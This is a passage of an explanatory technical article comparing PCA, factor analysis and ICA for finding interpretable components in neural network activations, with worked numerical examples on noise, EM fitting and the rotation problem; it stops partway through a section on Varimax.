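# Factor Analysis, PCA and ICA for Finding Interpretable Components in Neural Network Activations

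## Activations, components and the variables of a structured model

Principal component analysis (PCA), factor analysis (FA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that re-express a table of measurements as new variables. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes such methods as linear, meaning that each new variable is a weighted sum of the original ones. Factor analysis began in psychology as a way to explain why scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs, apply all three methods to the numbers inside a network, hoping that the new variables correspond to something a person can name.

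One argument for using factor analysis rather than PCA to find interpretable components is that its factors should better match the variables in an explanation of a network. Such an explanation usually consists of a few distinct variables with stated relations between them, and factor analysis assumes distinct, independent factors. Evaluating this argument requires some terms from statistics and from the study of neural networks.

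### Activations

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers, called the activation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token position at each layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, where researchers often collect activations.

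Running a network on many inputs and recording n activations of d numbers each gives a matrix with n rows and d columns. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, describe an example from earlier work on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. McGrath and colleagues ran it on 10,000 game states and recorded the output of one block of layers, which has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, for a total of 640,000 activations. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of PCA that allows no negative entries, to approximate this matrix as the product of a 640,000 × 36 matrix of scores and a 36 × 256 matrix of directions. One of the 36 directions had high scores on squares related to the opponent's developed diagonal moves.

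PCA, FA and ICA also produce scores and directions. The matrices are much larger for language models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a variant of factor analysis to 100 million activations at a time.

### Reading a score and writing a change

Reading a component means computing its score, which measures how strongly an activation expresses it. Writing a component means adding a vector to the activation to raise that score. Each operation needs a direction, and the two directions can differ.

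Take an activation with only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden variables, s₁ and s₂. Let s₁ contribute to the first coordinate only, and s₂ to both equally:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₂

Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises s₁ by one, but the first coordinate alone does not give the value of s₁ because it also includes s₂. The value of s₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is read along the direction (1, −1). The directions also differ for s₂, which is written along (1, 1) and read along (0, 1). If the writing directions are at right angles, as they are in PCA, each reading direction is the same as its writing direction up to scale.

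Neuroscientists have the same problem with electrodes and brain scans. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* (BCI stands for brain-computer interface) uses the terms "filter" for the reading weights and "pattern" for the writing weights. A channel may have a high filter weight because it helps subtract something else out, as the −1 does in the example above, rather than because it resembles the signal.

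In factor analysis, a factor's writing direction is its column of loadings, which lists how much each coordinate changes when the factor rises by one unit. Shafran and colleagues steer a language model by adding such columns to its residual stream, and estimate the scores with a different matrix.

### Covariance, independence and excess kurtosis

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if there is no linear trend between them, in which case they are uncorrelated. For a matrix of activations, the covariances of all pairs of coordinates form a d × d matrix, Σ, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal.

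Covariance also connects reading with writing. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses a formula from Haufe and colleagues: multiply the reading weights w by the covariance matrix, a = Σw, and the result is the writing pattern. The two-coordinate example is a quick check. If s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this matrix by the reading direction (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is the direction for writing s₁. (In general there is also a scale factor, and the components have to be uncorrelated with each other.)

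Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information at all about the other. Suppose a pair (u, v) takes one of four values with equal probability:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

Both means are zero and the product uv is always zero, so the covariance is zero. But u and v are dependent, since v has to be 0 whenever u is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Each new variable is either +0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the two are independent. The coordinates of the four points are therefore uncorrelated in both sets of axes but independent only in the rotated set, and we can't use covariance to distinguish the two sets. If two variables are jointly Gaussian (bell-curve) and uncorrelated, however, they are also independent.

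Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian. For a variable x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of (x − μ)⁴, divided by σ⁴, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a Gaussian. Fourth powers give great weight to rare large values, so a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large has positive excess kurtosis. For example, a variable that is 1 if a picture contains an elephant and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of about 95 if one picture in a hundred contains an elephant, and −2 if half of them do.

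### Two senses of "structured model"

A structured model describes something using distinct variables with stated relations between them. People use the term in two senses when they apply it to neural networks, and a method can succeed in one sense but fail in the other.

In the generative sense, the variables are hidden causes of the data. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply this to images in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Hidden variables (an elephant is present, a pink ball is present) produce a picture, and the network turns the picture into an activation. Both steps are highly nonlinear, but they argue that the two together can be linear, so that each hidden variable adds its own vector to the activation. To illustrate this, they generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and passed them through a vision network. The sum of the first two activations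 was close to the third, and the same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. They admit that assuming such variables exist in the world and generate the data is somewhat controversial; many researchers would rather say only that one can extract features from data.

Nobody has the true list of hidden variables behind natural data, but researchers can generate synthetic data from variables they choose. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations has its own token number. The training data consist of these numbers and a start-of-sequence marker, with nothing to indicate that a token is made of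 five parts. Because the researchers wrote the generative model, they know the hidden variables exactly and can compare them with what they find in the residual stream.

In the causal sense, the variables are steps in the network's own computation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use two-digit addition as one of their tasks. Their hypothesis is that a language model adds roughly as a schoolchild does, with a variable that records whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. To test it they use an interchange intervention:

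1. Run the language model on 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry.
3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, with the recorded part in place of the original.

If that part holds the carry, the output should now be 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the structured model's prediction. A variable that passes such a test is a causal variable.

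The choice of axes matters in these tests too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 0 or 1 and it has two hidden coordinates, which are the inputs turned by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, and the network gets all four cases right. The network represents p and q in directions rotated 20 degrees from its coordinates, so swapping a single coordinate does not swap a single variable. For example, suppose the input is p = 0, q = 1, and we replace h₁ with its value from the input p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ held p and h₂ held q, this would make both statements true, and the structured model would predict "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum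 is 1.54 and the output is "false". If we turn the axes back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap has the predicted effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines both the plain swap and the "distributed" swap, which works on variables spread over several coordinates.

The carry in the addition task is a step in working out the answer to "17 + 25", not a cause of the prompt, so it belongs in a causal account and need not appear in a generative one. Conversely, a hidden variable behind the data may leave a clear trace in the activations even if the rest of the network never uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that the literature often conflates representation formation, where a linear formula can decode the variable from the activation, with representation use, where the network's later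 computation depends on the variable. Decoding is evidence only for formation, so showing use requires an intervention.

In either sense, an investigator also has to choose the right variables. Lee and colleagues describe an example in a transformer trained on games of Othello. Linear decoders distinguished white stones from black ones in its activations with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead decoded whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer.

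### Sparse autoencoders

Most interpretability researchers would compare these three methods with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Hänni and colleagues describe, the SAE multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The resulting values are the scores, each of which multiplies a dictionary direction of length one. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total size of the scores, so most scores are zero on any one input. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has coordinates, to allow for superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal.

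### The argument for factor analysis

Parts of the argument are already in teaching material. Zhong (2026), in *Lecture 9*, of a statistics course on large language models, presents a "factor-analysis view of hidden states", in which concept vectors make up an activation and the value attached to each concept changes with the input. That view commits its holder to a linear mixture and to little else. To get from there to the conclusion that factor analysis finds the variables of a structured model takes four premises:

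1. Activations are a linear mixture of hidden variables.
2. Those hidden variables are independent of one another.
3. Whatever the mixture leaves over is private noise, meaning variation that belongs to a single coordinate and is shared with no other.
4. The method can tell the true variables from other mixtures that fit the data equally well.

Therefore the components that the method returns are the model's variables.

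ICA also starts from the first premise. In *A Short Introduction to Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen models each observed variable as a linear sum of hidden ones. Factor analysis's supposed advantage over PCA comes from the second and third premises, which it builds in by treating an activation as loadings times independent factors plus separate noise in every coordinate. Shafran and colleagues point out that standard PCA does not describe how the data arise and has no explicit noise term.

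The first three premises are about activations, and whether a network satisfies them does not depend on the method applied to it. The fourth is about the method. It must be a separate premise because of cases like the four points above, where two sets of axes give the same covariance but only one set has independent variables.

The strength of the conclusion depends on whether "structured model" is meant in a generative or a causal sense. In the generative sense, the conclusion is that the scores track the hidden causes of the data. The causal sense requires that changing a score changes the network's output as the model predicts. None of the four premises is about the output, so even someone who accepts them all would still have to run interventions to test the causal conclusion.

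## Total variance and shared variance: PCA and factor analysis

PCA and factor analysis both start from Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations. PCA works on total variance, including private variation, which a coordinate shares with no other. Factor analysis puts private variation in a separate term and uses its factors for the variation that coordinates share. This may make factors better candidates than principal components for the variables of a structured model, but that depends mostly on the third premise, that any variation the mixture doesn't explain is private noise.

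### PCA

Subtract the mean from every coordinate, so that the activations are centred on zero. For a direction u of length one, the score of an activation x is uᵀx, a weighted sum of its coordinates with the entries of u as weights. The variance of this score over the data is uᵀΣu. The first principal component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. At that direction Σu has to be parallel to u, because otherwise tilting u slightly towards Σu would increase the variance. So for some number λ,

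Σu = λu

A direction with this property is an eigenvector of Σ, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀΣu = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the scores. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, which is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the coordinates.

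The scores on different components are always uncorrelated. The covariance of the scores along u₁ and u₂ is u₁ᵀΣu₂ = λ₂u₁ᵀu₂, which is zero because the directions are at right angles.

Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, credit the variance derivation to Hotelling and give a complementary property that goes back to Pearson. If we project the data onto q orthogonal directions and rebuild them from the projections, the top q principal components leave the smallest total squared error. This makes PCA a good way to compress activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the components mean anything, or even that the large ones matter more than the small ones. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009), a set of notes for a data-mining course, points out that the component with the least variance may be the only one with any information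 about the question being asked. Zhong similarly cautions that the long tail of small components in a network's weight matrices may store rich and diverse knowledge.

A two-coordinate example shows how PCA can miss the hidden variables completely. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each with variance 1, and let s₁ write along (1, 0) and s₂ along (0.6, 0.8):

x₁ = s₁ + 0.6s₂
x₂ = 0.8s₂

The variance of x₁ is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, the variance of x₂ is 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The eigenvectors of this matrix are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.4. Substituting the hidden variables into the scores gives

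(2x₁ + x₂)/√5 = 0.89(s₁ + s₂)
(x₁ − 2x₂)/√5 = 0.45(s₁ − s₂)

The components are the sum and the difference of the hidden variables, up to scale, so neither is itself a hidden variable. If s₁ indicated whether a picture contained an elephant and s₂ whether it contained a pink ball, the first component would be high for either object and highest for both, and the second would contrast elephants with balls. A person could probably label both components, but the labels would be misleading.

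PCA recovers hidden variables when their directions are at right angles and their variances differ. Neither condition holds here, because the two writing directions are 53 degrees apart and the variances are equal. If s₂ wrote along (0, 1) instead, the directions would be perpendicular, but Σ would be the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, so PCA software would return an essentially arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions.

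Factor analysis does not solve the problem in this example either, because many pairs of loading vectors reproduce the same Σ, including PCA's pair after rescaling. Its advantage over PCA must come from cases with noise.

### The factor analysis model

Factor analysis describes each activation as

x = Wz + e

Here z is a list of k factors, W is the d × k matrix of loadings, and e is noise. The factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is also Gaussian and is independent of the factors. Its covariance matrix Ψ is diagonal, so each coordinate has its own noise variance and the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates. *Factor Analysis, Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis, Variational Inference, and Variational Autoencoder* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) presents the model as a procedure that generates data by drawing the factors, projecting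 them into the larger space with W, shifting the result by the mean, and adding noise.

In *Factor Models* (2016), Shalizi derives the same equation from PCA. Keeping only the largest components approximates the data, and adding a residual makes the equation exact. It becomes a statistical model only when we treat the residual as a random variable with its own distribution. He then lists the model's assumptions. Those about means and variances can always be met by centring and rescaling the variables. The assumptions that could be false are that the factors are uncorrelated with each other, that the noise terms are uncorrelated with each other, and that the noise is uncorrelated with the factors.

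These assumptions determine the covariance matrix. Multiplying out (Wz + e)(Wz + e)ᵀ and averaging, the cross terms vanish because noise and factors are uncorrelated, the average of zzᵀ is the identity, and what remains is

Σ = WWᵀ + Ψ

Ψ is diagonal, so WWᵀ alone has to account for every covariance between different coordinates. With one factor, the covariance of coordinates i and j is the product of their loadings, wᵢwⱼ, and the variance of coordinate i is wᵢ² + ψᵢ, where ψᵢ is its noise variance. If a coordinate has a large variance but no covariance with the others, the model can assign all of that variance to ψᵢ. Tipping and Bishop see this as the fundamental difference from PCA, which in effect treats variance and covariance identically.

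The scores have to be estimated, since nobody observes z. Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2010), in *PCA, FA and EM*, derive the estimate with Bayes' rule. The probability of z given x is proportional to the prior probability of z times the probability of x given z, which is

exp(−½[zᵀz + (x − Wz)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − Wz)])

Collecting the terms in z shows that this is again a Gaussian. Its mean, the posterior mean, serves as the score:

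ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹x

Multiplying by Ψ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its noise variance, so noisy coordinates count for less. The identity matrix comes from the prior and shrinks the estimate towards zero, more strongly when the data are noisy. The matrix in front of x is the reading matrix. Shafran and colleagues use this formula to compute their scores.

### Fitting the model

PCA needs a single eigenvector computation. Factor analysis has no such closed-form solution, so its users search for the W and Ψ that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to the observed data.

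If someone could observe the factors, the fit would be an ordinary regression of each coordinate on them: the slopes would be the loadings, and the variance of the residuals would be the private noise. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the factors and running that regression. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, give the steps as follows:

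1. Choose starting values for W and Ψ.
2. For each activation, compute the expected factors ẑ = βx, where β = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹ is another way to write the reading matrix above. Compute also the expected products of the factors, E[zzᵀ] = I − βW + ẑẑᵀ.
3. Update the loadings: sum xẑᵀ over all activations, and multiply by the inverse of the sum of E[zzᵀ].
4. Update the noise: average xxᵀ − Wẑxᵀ over all activations, using the new W, and keep only the diagonal.
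5. Go back to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Step 2 is the E-step, and steps 3 and 4 are the M-step. Ghojogh and colleagues explain the alternation with a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The E-step raises the bound until it touches the log-likelihood at the current parameters, and the M-step then moves the parameters to where the bound is highest. The likelihood therefore never falls from one round to the next, though the algorithm may need many rounds. (Anyone who implements their version should know that it leaves out the term ẑẑᵀ in step 2. The remaining part, I − βW, is the uncertainty about the factors, which is the same for every activation.)

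Instead of EM, Shafran and colleagues minimize the negative log-likelihood by gradient descent, which is also used to train the networks themselves.

### One noisy coordinate

Suppose an activation has four coordinates and one factor, with loadings (1, 1, 1, 0) and noise variances (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 9). The first three coordinates each have variance 1.5 and covariance 1 with one another. The fourth has variance 9 and zero covariance with the other three. The total variance is 13.5.

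PCA's first component is coordinate 4 alone, with eigenvalue 9 (67 per cent of the total variance). The second is the direction of the factor, (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, with eigenvalue 3.5 (26 per cent). An investigator who kept only the first component would therefore discard the factor and be left with noise.

Factor analysis with one factor recovers the loadings up to sign. The covariances among the first three coordinates are all 1, so w₁w₂ = w₁w₃ = w₂w₃ = 1, which is possible only if all three loadings are 1 or all three are −1. The covariances with coordinate 4 are zero, so its loading must be zero. EM finds these loadings even from a poor starting point. The table shows its progress on the exact covariance matrix when every loading and noise variance starts at 1.

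| Round | Loading, coordinates 1–3 | Loading, coordinate 4 | Noise, coordinates 1–3 | Noise, coordinate 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 5.69 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 8.92 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 9.00 |

In the first round, the factor moves towards coordinate 4, as PCA's first component does, because that coordinate dominates the estimated scores. But the update also raises the coordinate's noise variance to 5.69, so the coordinate has less weight in the next round's scores and its loading falls towards zero.

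With the fitted values, WᵀΨ⁻¹W is 3/0.5 = 6, and the score is

ẑ = (2/7)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

If the factor is 1 and the noise is zero, the three coordinates add up to 3 and the score is 6/7, slightly below the true value because the score is pulled towards zero. The posterior variance is 1/7. Ghahramani and Hinton note that PCA has no equivalent measure of uncertainty, and they describe it as not robust to independent noise in the coordinates, the weakness this example illustrates.

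A simple remedy within PCA is to standardize the coordinates first. Dividing each one by its standard deviation gives all four a variance of 1 and makes the covariances among the first three 2/3. The first component is then (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, with 58 per cent of the variance, and coordinate 4 drops to the second component, with 25 per cent.

Standardizing the coordinates works perfectly here because the three that share the factor are equally noisy. If the noise variance of coordinate 3 rises from 0.5 to 8 and nothing else changes, PCA on the standardized coordinates still finds the factor as its first component. But after conversion back to the original units, that component's entry for coordinate 3 is 1.6 times its entries for coordinates 1 and 2, although the true loadings are equal. Factor analysis still recovers equal loadings, and when estimating the factor score it gives coordinate 3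 one sixteenth of the weight it gives each of the other two.

The two methods also differ less when a factor is spread over more coordinates. If m coordinates each have loading 1 and noise variance 0.5, the variance along the factor's direction is m + 0.5. At m = 3 this is less than the noisy coordinate's variance of 9, but from m = 9 on it is greater, and PCA finds the factor first even without standardizing. A language model's residual stream has thousands of coordinates. If a feature is spread over hundreds of them and no single coordinate has a very large variance, the two methods should return nearly the same direction for it.

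### Equal noise in every coordinate

Tipping and Bishop built a version of PCA that is a probability model like factor analysis. Probabilistic PCA keeps the equation x = Wz + e and the independent Gaussian factors, but gives the noise the same variance σ² in every coordinate, so that

Σ = WWᵀ + σ²I

This kind of noise is isotropic, meaning equal in all directions. The restriction allows a closed-form solution. The best σ² is the average of the eigenvalues that the model leaves out, and the best loadings are the top eigenvectors of Σ, each multiplied by √(λ − σ²), where λ is its eigenvalue. Rotating the factors doesn't change the fit. As σ² goes to zero, the posterior-mean scores become those of ordinary PCA, apart from scale.

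*The curse of isotropy* (2023) states the assumption in terms of the spectrum, where all eigenvalues after the first q must be equal. Factor analysis and PCA find the same subspace when the noise is isotropic. Tipping and Bishop and *HePPCAT* (2021) both point out that the subspaces generally differ otherwise. *HePPCAT* is about another kind of unequal noise, which varies from one sample to the next. Factor analysis does not allow for this, since Ψ is the same for every activation, and the scaled eigenvectors are no longer the best fit either.

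In the four-coordinate example, probabilistic PCA with one factor sets σ² to the average of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 1.5, and puts its only factor on coordinate 4 with a loading of √7.5 = 2.74. Both methods now have a likelihood, so we can compare them. Factor analysis has the higher log-likelihood by about 0.67 per activation, so we would prefer it even with a modest amount of data.

But probabilistic PCA with two factors fits the one-factor model's covariance matrix exactly, because the two eigenvalues it leaves out are both 0.5. Its factors have loadings (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2.92), and every coordinate has noise variance 0.5. Since the two Gaussian models have the same covariance matrix, they assign the same likelihood to any data. Both also have eight free parameters. Factor analysis has four loadings and four noise variances, while probabilistic PCA has eight loadings and one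 noise variance, less one for the rotation. They differ in how they explain coordinate 4, which is noise in factor analysis but has its own hidden variable in probabilistic PCA.

This matters for the example, because I called coordinate 4 noise when I set it up.

The covariance matrix alone does not justify the label. Suppose coordinate 4 is the only neuron that responds to elephants. Its variation is a real feature, quite possibly one that later layers use, but one-factor factor analysis discards it for the same reason that it discards noise. PCA would have made it the first component. Factor analysis is the better method only if variation confined to a single coordinate is unimportant.

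Probabilistic PCA also has a practical advantage for interpretation, because extracting more principal components leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In factor analysis, as Tipping and Bishop note, neither factor in a two-factor model need match the factor in a one-factor model, so labels given to the factors may no longer apply when the number of factors changes.

### Two kinds of independence

The argument for factor analysis relies on the factors being independent of each other. Factor analysis also assumes, separately, that the coordinates are independent of each other once the factors are known.

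Independence between the factors barely distinguishes factor analysis from PCA, whose scores are uncorrelated on any data set. Factor analysis assumes full independence, but for Gaussian factors this adds nothing to being uncorrelated, and the fit uses only the means and covariances of the data. The estimated scores of factor analysis may be correlated, since their covariance matrix, WᵀΣ⁻¹W, need not be diagonal. This happens because factors that are independent beforehand become dependent once we see a coordinate they share. Shalizi explains that the coordinate's value fixes the sum of the factors' contributions and the noise, so if one contribution is larger, the rest must be smaller.

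The diagonal Ψ means that the coordinates are independent given the factors, which Ghahramani and Hinton call one of the key assumptions of the model. On a natural causal reading, the factors are the only common causes of the coordinates, so holding the factors fixed should leave no dependence between the coordinates. This is a good reason to think that factor analysis resembles a structured model in the generative sense.

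PCA residuals can be correlated, unlike the noise terms in factor analysis. In the standardized version of the example, PCA finds the right direction, but subtracting the first component from the data leaves residuals in the first three coordinates with variance 2/9 and covariance −1/9, a correlation of −0.5. The component includes some of the private noise as well as the shared variation, so subtracting it makes these residuals negatively correlated.

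Probabilistic PCA also makes the coordinates independent given the factors, because its noise covariance, σ²I, is diagonal. Factor analysis adds a separate noise variance for each coordinate. The case for factor analysis over PCA therefore depends on the third premise, and hardly at all on the independence of the hidden variables.

### Private noise depends on the coordinates

"Private" means private to a coordinate, so the premise can hold in one set of axes and fail in another. Take the four-coordinate example again and turn coordinates 1 and 4 by 45 degrees:

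y₁ = (x₁ + x₄)/√2
y₄ = (x₄ − x₁)/√2

The rotated activations contain the same information, and the factor is still there, with loadings (0.71, 1, 1, −0.71). But y₁ and y₄ each mix noise from both old coordinates, and their noise now has covariance (9 − 0.5)/2 = 4.25, which a diagonal Ψ cannot represent.

Charles Spearman, who introduced factor analysis in 1904, used a check that makes the failure visible. With one factor, every covariance is a product of two loadings, so for any four coordinates

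cov(1, 2) × cov(3, 4) = cov(1, 4) × cov(2, 3)

because both sides equal w₁w₂w₃w₄. In the original coordinates both sides are zero. In the turned ones the left side is 0.71 × (−0.71) = −0.5 and the right side is 3.75 × 1 = 3.75. No one-factor model can fit the turned data, although one fitted the same data perfectly before.

According to Tipping and Bishop, if we rotate the axes of the data, the results of PCA and probabilistic PCA rotate with them, but the results of factor analysis can change completely. If we rescale individual coordinates, factor analysis adjusts its loadings and noise variances to match, but the results of PCA can change completely, as we saw with standardizing. PCA therefore needs coordinates on comparable scales, while factor analysis needs an appropriate choice of coordinates.

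Passing Spearman's check does not prove that the factor exists. Spearman found that schoolchildren's grades roughly satisfied it and concluded that a single general factor of intelligence must exist, which Shalizi calls a logical fallacy. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* describes Thomson's rival model, in which each measurement is the sum of a random selection from a very large number of independent variables. Two measurements covary in proportion to the number of variables they share, which on average is a product of two numbers, one for each measurement. The covariances therefore look like those of a one-factor model, even though Thomson's model has no single common factor. A layer in superposition also mixes many features into each coordinate, but its weights can be negative as well as positive, in which case the overlaps would partly cancel.

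### Does a network have private noise?

Factor analysis developed in fields where each coordinate is a measurement. An exam question can suit some pupils for reasons unrelated to ability, and an electrode picks up its own interference. Ghahramani and Hinton interpret Ψ as sensor noise of this kind, so they use one Ψ for all parts of the data. Shafran and colleagues also fit a single diagonal Ψ for all regions of the residual stream.

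Activations are read directly from the network, so no sensor adds measurement error. Apart from rounding, a trained network gives the same activation every time it runs on the same input, unless it injects randomness on purpose. The variance in Ψ therefore comes from differences between inputs. "Noise" can only mean variation that the chosen number of factors does not account for, and some of it may become a factor if the model is allowed more.

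The premise is easiest to defend for the neurons inside a layer, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. Rotating the activations there would change what the network computes, so it makes sense to speak of variation that belongs to a single coordinate. But that variation is activity that one neuron shares with no other, like that of the elephant neuron above, so it is harder to dismiss as noise here than elsewhere.

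There is less reason to treat individual coordinates as special in the residual stream. Layers mostly read from it and write to it through matrices. If we rotated the stream and adjusted these matrices to compensate, the network would compute the same outputs, setting aside normalization steps that treat coordinates individually, but factor analysis could return different factors. Training may still give some coordinates a special role, since common optimizers scale each weight's update separately, but this should be checked for each network.

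The diagonal form also restricts Σ strongly. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters, while a factor analysis with ten factors has about 45,000. Such a restriction is very useful when there is little data. Tipping and Bishop fitted several Gaussian models to 38 viruses with 18 measurements each. Probabilistic PCA with two factors had a prediction error of 14.8, against 3,193.5 for the unrestricted model, which overfitted badly. But *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* warns that if the true covariance matrix does not have the assumed form, the estimate stays biased however much data one collects. Interpretability researchers can collect hundreds of millions of activations, so the restriction is less useful to them and the bias is a greater concern.

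One could test the premise on real activations by fitting factor analysis and probabilistic PCA with the same number of factors and comparing their likelihoods on held-out data, then repeating the comparison after randomly rotating the activations. The rotation leaves the likelihood of probabilistic PCA unchanged. If factor analysis has a clearly higher held-out likelihood in the original coordinates but not after the rotation, then the original coordinates have private variation of unequal size. Determining whether that variation is noise or a set of single-coordinate features would require an interchange intervention on the private part of a coordinate.

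## Why uncorrelated factors are not yet unique

Even if a network's hidden variables were independent and everything else in its activations were noise specific to each neuron, factor analysis could return the wrong variables, because many different sets of factors produce exactly the same covariance matrix. The argument's fourth premise, that the method can tell these sets apart, is false for standard Gaussian factor analysis.

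### Every rotation fits equally well

Let Q be any k × k orthogonal matrix, so that QQᵀ = I, and replace the loadings W with WQ. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and Σ = WWᵀ + Ψ stays the same. The factors that go with the new loadings are Qᵀz, because WQ times Qᵀz is Wz. They have mean zero and covariance QᵀQ = I, and since they are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are also independent. The rotated model therefore satisfies every assumption of the original one. The likelihood depends on the loadings only through Σ, so the two models tie on any data set, however large.

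If the true factors are Gaussian and independent, factor analysis cannot identify them by assuming independence, because infinitely many rotated versions of them are also Gaussian and independent.

The data can still determine the subspace that the factors span, because the columns of WQ are combinations of the columns of W. They can also determine the part of each activation that the factors account for, but not the axes within the subspace. Specifying those axes takes k(k − 1)/2 angles, which is 45 for ten factors and 1,225 for fifty. The EM algorithm stops at whichever rotation its starting values lead to. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, credit the formal result to Anderson and Rubin (1956) and note that textbooks still report it, usually just before they recommend rotating the factors.

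### Two readings of six coordinates

An activation might have six coordinates and two factors. Coordinates 1 to 3 have a loading of 1 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and coordinates 4 to 6 have the reverse. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives every loading an absolute value of about 0.707.

| Coordinates | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
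| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The covariance of coordinates 1 and 2 is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 with the original loadings and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with the rotated ones. The covariance of coordinates 1 and 4 is 0 with the original loadings and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the rotated ones. The covariances of the other pairs also match.

The two sets of loadings suggest different interpretations. If the coordinates were marks on six exam questions, three on reading and three on arithmetic, the original factors would look like verbal and numerical ability. After the rotation, the first factor would look like general ability because it raises all six marks, while the second raises arithmetic marks and lowers reading marks. An examiner who had only the covariances of the marks could not choose between these interpretations.

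The same pattern occurs in real data. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) reproduces loadings for six questionnaire items, three on solving engineering problems and three on interest in engineering. Before rotation, all six items load between 0.63 and 0.80 on the first factor, and the second factor contrasts the two groups. After rotation, each item loads between 0.79 and 0.91 on the factor for its own group and below 0.2 on the other.

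### Varimax and oblique rotation

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is the most popular way to choose a rotation. It looks for the orthogonal Q that makes the squared loadings in each column vary as much as possible. If λᵢⱼ is the rotated loading of coordinate i on factor j, Varimax maximizes

Σⱼ [ meanᵢ(λᵢⱼ⁴) − (meanᵢ(λᵢⱼ²))² ]

where the expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column j. A column scores highly if it has a few large loadings and many near zero.

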